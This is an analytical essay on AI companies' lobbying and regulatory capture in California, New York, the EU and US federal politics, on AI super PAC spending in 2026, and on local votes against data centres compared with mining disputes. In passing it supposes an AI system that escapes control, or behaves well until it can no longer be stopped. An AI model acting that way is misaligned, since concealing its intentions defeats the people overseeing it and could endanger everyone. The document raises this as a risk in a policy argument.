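The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters (about two out of 75). In Wei and colleagues' study, by contrast, interviewees identified advocacy as important in 13 of 17 interviews. Reuters reporters at a summit can quote a chief executive's speech, but they rarely see the private meetings. The counts therefore measure what journalists reported and are weak evidence of how often companies used each method.

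The coding also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of them. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and on none for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. Some of the mechanisms stretch the meaning of capture. A company that ignores copyright law may simply be breaking the law, and calling this capture would require evidence that the authorities allowed it for the company's benefit.

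One of the 27 mechanisms is "ethics washing", in which a company presents itself as protecting safety without taking meaningful action. This resembles reputational cover, and it could describe some warnings of catastrophe. But Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. Comparing companies' requests with successive drafts of a law gives stronger evidence of causation, although a legislator may have had other reasons for making a change that a company wanted.

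### Five sets of rules

The table compares what four developers wanted with what happened to five measures. Google and Meta often worked through trade associations, which makes their individual positions harder to establish.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Lost a new regulator and most penalties before harm, then vetoed |
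| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count | Opposed through trade groups | Lobbied against | Lost its independent audits |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticised an earlier version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Lower fines and no ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed with reservations | Refused | Human rights protections became optional |
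| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted relief from state laws | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. Early versions would also have created a new state regulator and let the attorney general seek penalties for poor precautions before any harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic objected to both provisions, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state should concentrate on holding companies responsible for disasters.

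Legislators removed the proposed regulator from the bill in August and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Wiener said that the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns, so the link between the company's request and the bill's text is unusually clear. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

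Anthropic had weakened the bill for every developer, including itself, which is the opposite of raising a barrier to competitors. Whether the public lost depends on how sound Anthropic's argument was. The threat of a penalty after a catastrophe may not prevent one, but a badly chosen mandatory test could waste effort that would have made a model safer. Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which he thought could be just as dangerous.

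Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a bill based mainly on transparency. The July version still required large developers to hire independent auditors, though only from 2030. Industry groups had long complained that such audits were too burdensome, and legislators deleted the requirement in early September. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later.

Of the five cases, this deletion is the best evidence of capture by weak rules. The public lost a form of independent verification, even though experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto had recommended outside assessment of developers' claims. But the deletion doesn't prove capture, because two other facts could also explain it: Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had rejected his previous bill, and there were few qualified auditors. Evidence that a developer had asked for the deletion, and that legislators had made it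 for that reason, would settle the question.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. It had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency as complying with California's rules. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for incident reporting in place of its own, but allows no such substitute for the law's other requirements.

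The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that large fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

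Governor Hochul negotiated changes to the act before signing it. The changes cut the highest fines by 90 percent and removed the ban, which brought the act close to the California law that the largest developers already had to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and repeated their calls for a federal law. The ban would have been the closest thing in either state to a legal stop rule, so removing it hurt the public more than cutting the fines did.

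OpenAI began lobbying in Europe before it issued its best-known warnings. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The following spring, Altman called for regulation in Washington. The final AI Act did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk, though it created separate duties for the most powerful ones.

Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker over successive drafts, which companies helped to prepare, until protections for human rights were optional. The code's compulsory list of dangers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers had already emphasised most of these in their warnings and safety frameworks. This overlap supports Kayser-Bril's complaint about official priorities better than any survey of the public could, but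 the companies' warnings may not have caused it. Independent scientists had raised the same dangers, and the AI Act required the drafters to concentrate on systemic risks.

Meta objected that the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. Google warned that the code could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Google and Meta lobbied for the ban. OpenAI had already asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Amodei publicly called the ban too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

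After the Senate removed the ban, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, although Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state AI regulation. California's law took effect in January 2026.

### What the election money bought

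The dispute over state laws then moved into the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations do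 not represent OpenAI's policy, but the donations make the company's calls for regulation less credible.

Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group linked to a rival network of super PACs. The group's priorities included more transparency from AI companies, controls on chip exports and opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic justified the gift partly with a general warning that powerful AI systems could act out of their users' control.

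Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would support candidates. But when Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither donation could be used to influence an election. The restriction has limited practical effect if the group can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donations on campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

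Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million during the year.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in which Bores was a candidate. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Despite Public First's higher spending, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not produce a nominee opposed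 to regulation.

The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Meta set aside $65 million for four super PACs, then took back $25 million during the summer. Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in California's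 legislative races. These donors wanted to influence laws on data centres as well as AI.

These sums show how much the donors cared about regulation, but spending amounts to capture only if it changes a rule. It may also have effects that don't appear in election results. A legislator who watched millions of dollars go into defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record.

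### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

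Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because start-ups can be Anthropic's customers or its competitors. Anthropic could benefit from rules that helped start-ups building apps on Claude and hurt those offering cheaper models. The exemption is better evidence because anyone can check it.

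SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is also high. An Nvidia H100 chip that performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the computing would cost nearly $140 million. Most start-ups use far less computing than this, so the law doesn't apply to them. Amodei's description of the exemption was slightly too generous, because a developer that crosses the threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, however low its revenue.

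In July 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million for a national transparency law. California's legislators exempted more companies than Anthropic's threshold would have, which gives Sacks a small point. He has a better one about developers just above California's threshold. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.01%. The smaller company's burden would be more than 100 times as heavy relative to its revenue, but even 1% is unlikely to drive a frontier developer out of business.

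The charge of regulatory capture mostly fails for the state laws. Anthropic supported rules that bound itself and its largest competitors, and its requests on SB 1047 made the bill less demanding for everyone. It also had little success winning over the federal government, which forced two of its models off the market in June 2026.

Sacks has a stronger case on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his objection to treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. Sacks noted that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He argued that such a label would stop others from doing the same, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Such a restriction would hurt small American firms and could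 lead some of them to use Anthropic's models instead.

The testing law that Anthropic called for in September 2026 raises a similar problem. A government that could block unsafe models would have good reason to be stricter with open ones, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. That strictness would also protect companies that sell access to closed models. A fair version of the law might base its tests on what a model can do, have the government pay for testing small developers' models, and give Anthropic's models the same risk of being blocked.

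### Who benefits from the accusation

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests. Their examples include statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist. Andreessen and Horowitz have since become two of the largest donors to Leading the Future. If legislators believe that every safety rule is a plot by Anthropic, they may pass none. Companies that wanted no rules would then have captured policy themselves, by accusing others of using strict rules to do so.

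Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline developers instead of a system of government approval. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying of public fears, "I think this is becoming a panic." His advice fairly challenges companies that could slow down without waiting for a law. But it would leave them to judge the danger themselves, and the main check would be lawsuits, which work poorly for the largest disasters.

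Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, partly shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Restoring the audits deleted in California would be a good start, because they would subject the largest developers to a check that Anthropic did not insist on and much of the industry opposed.

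## Data centre votes and the limits of the mining comparison

AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026, but some voters had a more direct say over the industry. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Opponents of data centres won 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). AI developers need local permission for these buildings, much as mining companies do for mines, so the votes are the closest parallel in AI to the referendum in Tambogrande.

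### Forty wins for the opponents

Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven. The measures differed in strength, as Trapnell explains in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Piqua, Granville and several other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

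Some results had immediate consequences. A ban in Trenton, Ohio, stopped the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project and cast doubt on another data centre already under construction, according to Nissley's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). Meta was planning a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, a city of 20,000. Voters there passed the ban and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, as Ali reported in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026).

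*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters sided against data centres and that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures by petition. Towns where people organise a petition are probably more hostile to data centres than average. But these towns may not be unusual, because 76% of midterm voters in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

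The opposition also reached state governments. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres. Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits for them. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

Projects had been stalling for months before the election. Data Center Watch, a group that sells research on political risk, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March (*Q1 2026*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months. These totals overstate the damage to the industry because they include the full value of projects that were only delayed. Vincent's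 *CBRE* (2026) describes record construction in the first half of 2026.

### Why people object

A Pew survey from September 2026, cited in Pringle's *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (2026), found that Americans' main reason for disliking data centres is concern about the environment, followed by home energy costs and the quality of life of people nearby. Bapna notes in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* that 51% of Americans were broadly receptive to a local data centre just over a year earlier, whereas 75% now say they would oppose one. The two figures come from different polls, so the true change may be smaller.

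The most disputed objection to data centres is that they raise electricity bills. Kiran Garimella, who has studied data centres, argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (2026) that they did not raise bills through 2024 and lowered them in some places. A large customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. But much of the AI construction came after 2024, so people who blamed data centres for their bills in 2026 may have been right.

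Garimella doubts that such complaints explain the anger. About 70% of people in both parties oppose data centres, whether or not they live near one, and residents often refuse to believe anything a company promises. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes data centres as a stand-in for larger worries about AI, jobs and inequality. If so, the executives' warnings of catastrophe may have added to the opposition by making people distrust the whole enterprise. But the opposition cannot have started with their warnings in September 2026, because the largest wave of stalled projects came in the first three months of the year.

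### What the companies offered

Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle responded by holding town halls, giving up some tax breaks and sponsoring community groups. Stan, in *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (2026), reports mixed results. Microsoft promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise household bills, and to stop asking for local tax breaks. Anthropic also promised to cover the grid costs its facilities create.

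Nobody appears to have compared towns that received such offers with similar towns that did not, so it is hard to say how much the offers helped. Garimella thinks money can make matters worse because residents who are suddenly offered a lot of it assume there is a catch. Some projects still won approval. In October 2026 the planning commission in Van Buren Township, Michigan, approved Google's site plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, the last major permit approval it needed, according to House's *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (2026). A commission made that decision, whereas in Piqua the voters overruled their officials.

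### Saline Township says no

In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of about 2,300 people, to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data centre, now a joint project of Oracle and OpenAI. The developer offered $3.2 million, most of it for emergency services and the rest for a community fund and old cemeteries (Planet Detroit, 2025). The planning commission unanimously opposed the rezoning. More than 100 people came to the township board's meeting on 10 September, most of them against the project, and some fought back tears (WEMU, *Saline Township rejects data center rezoning*, 2025). The board rejected the request by four votes to one.

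Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They accused the township of "exclusionary zoning", unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land, and argued that Michigan's constitution forbids it. The board settled within weeks. A court judgment of 15 October let the project proceed in return for $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community investment and $8 million for fire services, Planet Detroit reported. The settlement also required the developer to conserve water and limit noise.

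The township's refusal had raised the developer's offer from $3.2 million to $14 million, or about $6,000 per resident. Many residents still wanted to stop the project. They sought a referendum, but a zoning vote by the board blocked it in January 2026, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026). The Sun Times News (2026) reported that the board also voted unanimously to restore the site's former zoning, after hearing that this would not stop construction.

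The passage of time helped the developers, as it does in mining, where projects are easiest to stop early. By the time a court heard a challenge to the settlement, the developers had paid the electricity company a non-refundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of equipment, Planet Detroit reported. Construction had begun by June 2026, when Obando's *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (2026) reported around 700 union workers.

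In July the township had to decide on a tax break that would save Oracle and OpenAI $147 million a year. By then the project's cost had reached $43 billion. Gardner explains in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (2026) that the court judgment required the deal. The board approved the tax break but limited it to the project's original cost of $4.8 billion, according to Lee's *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (2026). If the saving shrinks in proportion, it will be about $16 million a year.

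The township therefore improved the terms but could not enforce its refusal. In eastern India, the Supreme Court had required the consent of village councils, and Vedanta lost its mine. In Michigan, a developer could challenge the community's decision in court.

### Garimella's case for local leverage

Garimella argues that, for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something large technology companies need, namely land, zoning and permits. People who disliked social media's effect on society could delete their accounts, but the companies hardly noticed. To build a data centre, a company needs approval from a particular town, which can refuse.

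Data centres also have few local defenders. Factories polluted towns but employed many of their residents, whereas a data centre the size of a shopping mall may need only a few hundred technicians and guards once it is running. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor quoted in the Ford School's *Green*, complains that such facilities extract natural resources while the benefits go to technology companies and billionaires. People have long said the same of mines, though a mine like Cobre Panamá employs thousands.

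Garimella thinks the companies are caught in a loop. They promise that AI will cure diseases and speed up science, but say they need far more computing power to deliver this. They need public consent to build it, and the public wants to see the benefits first.

The argument explains Piqua and Trenton well. It fits Saline less well, because control over zoning protects a town much less if a developer can overturn the decision in court. Developers have also sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over its zoning, according to Fortune (2026). State legislatures can also take local powers away. West Virginia reduced local control over data centres in 2025, though New Hampshire defeated a similar bill in May 2026, as Resilience reported. The bans that Ohio towns passed in November have not yet faced either kind of challenge.

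### Bills and water, but not models

Local opponents have won concessions, but the subjects of those concessions are narrow.

| Decision or promise | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Settlement in Saline Township | Farmland, fire services, community funds, water and noise |
| Oracle's promises for the Saline site | Cooling water, electricity costs and battery storage |
| Pledges by Microsoft and Anthropic | Electricity costs and, for Microsoft, local taxes |
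| Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas | Would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights |
| Local bans in Ohio | Whether companies may build, or how much power they may use |

According to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026), Oracle described its promises in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI's chief scientist warned about losing control of AI. Nothing in the table would require OpenAI to test a model before training a stronger one, or let an outsider check the results. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found that governments were increasingly restricting data centres before anyone proposed one, but these rules too concerned land use, infrastructure, water and electricity.

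The main attempt to connect data centres with the dangers of AI is a national moratorium on data centres, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some campaigners see it as a way to force the industry to accept safeguards against catastrophe. No such measure has passed, and local leverage has so far made some companies accountable for noise and water but not for the danger their executives describe.

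Opposition could still affect safety indirectly by making computing scarce. Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks AI companies depend on a steady stream of new products to keep investors' money coming, so delays in building data centres could hurt them badly. But a shortage would not make developers more careful with the large amount of computing they already have, and blocking new sites would not prevent training runs that existing sites can handle. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's safety law applies, takes about 69 million chip-hours on the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia's H100. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a one-gigawatt site could power about 700,000 of them and finish the run in roughly four days.

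A town that did care about model safety would also struggle to make it a condition of a building permit. American courts require permit conditions to relate to the project's effects on the land and its surroundings, and a requirement to audit OpenAI's models would be hard to defend on that basis. States have more freedom with tax breaks, which they do not have to give. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, a figure Ruddock cites in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the exemption. The state could instead keep it only for data centres whose users accept independent audits of their most capable models.

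### Where the comparison with mining fails

A mine threatens particular people, who can organise. At Ekati, the Canadian government could tell BHP which Indigenous groups to negotiate with because those groups hunted in the area. A frontier model that escaped control or helped someone build a biological weapon could endanger everyone, not just the people a township board or village council represents.

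This also weakens a town's reason to bargain over safety. Saline's residents make up about one in 3.6 million of the world's people. If they gave up $14 million to make AI slightly safer, they would bear the whole cost and receive a tiny share of the benefit. They can reasonably ask for a fire engine even if they care about human extinction. This is less of a problem in ordinary mining disputes, because a community that turns down a mine's money often protects its own water by doing so.

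Newmont could not move Conga's gold to a friendlier region, but a company that loses one site for a data centre can look for another. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance whom Pringle quotes, expects that when one community rejects a data centre, "another will welcome the investment, jobs, and tax revenues". Atlanta has already overtaken Northern Virginia in data centre construction, according to Vincent. A trained model is even easier to move, since anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on suitable computers elsewhere.

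However, data centres are only partly mobile, because they need large sites, fast connections and enormous amounts of power, and few places offer all three. If states with 45% of planned capacity did restrict them, developers would have trouble moving everything at once. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, points to two other ways around local opposition. The Trump administration has signalled that it may override states' objections and use federal land, and engineers are making capable models smaller and cheaper to run. If models keep improving in this way, control over large data centres will matter less.

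Mining also differs because companies have often lost consent after people had seen the damage. Opponents of the Conga mine had seen the mercury spill at Yanacocha, and they were still there to refuse another mine. The worst catastrophe that AI executives describe might leave nobody to refuse consent.

That difference matters less if smaller accidents come first and resemble the larger danger. Conga's opponents learned from the spill, and the public could learn about the dangers of AI from the July break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations. But people cannot count on a useful warning. Groningen had many small earthquakes before the strong ones, and the experts still set their maximum too low. An AI system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would give even less warning.

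Competition also makes it harder for an AI developer to stop alone. When a mining company abandons a deposit, the ore usually stays in the ground and the nearby lake is safe from that mine. An AI developer that stops loses its position without removing the danger, because its competitors can build the same capabilities. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimated Anthropic's delay at six weeks for the company but only two or three days for the frontier.

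Governments reason similarly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Pringle that America's biggest advantage over its global competitors is its ability to build computing capacity. President Trump claimed that communities that refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026). Opponents of mines also hear that they are blocking national prosperity, but they rarely hear that their refusal will give a rival country a decisive technology.

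### Who else could withhold something

These differences weaken the case for relying on towns, but mining communities did not always win alone. In Panama and India, supreme court rulings made local opposition effective. A national government can also act for people who have no local representative, as the US government did, whatever its motive, when it forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A government can restrict all the developers in its country at once, so no company would have to stop alone, but the government would need agreements with other countries to deal with foreign competitors.

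Governments and others also control things that developers need besides land:

- **Chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the United States already restricts their export. A rule about who may buy them in large numbers would follow a developer from one town to the next, but would do little about chips already sold.
- **Power.** A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Utilities and their regulators can refuse or delay a connection, though they usually consider cost and reliability, not what a customer's models can do.
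- **Staff.** Skilled researchers are scarce, and many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practice. They could refuse to work on a model they considered unsafe. If the most cautious ones simply resigned, the decisions would pass to people who worried less.
- **Capital.** Gadinis wants large investors to set conditions before they pay for data centres, and to give affected communities, non-profits and academics a part in setting them. Investors could add conditions about model safety, but those who bought Anthropic's shares in November did not insist on any, and the investors with most influence over BP wanted more oil.

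All four could influence model safety more directly than a zoning board can, but they lack the residents' motive. The people of Piqua had to live beside Meta's data centre, whereas a chip maker or an investor profits from AI's growth and shares the danger with everyone else.

National governments have a similar conflict of interest. Pringle cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related spending accounted for almost one percentage point of real American economic growth in the first half of 2025, and without that spending growth would have nearly stopped. The Dutch ministry that kept the Groningen field open had much the same conflict.
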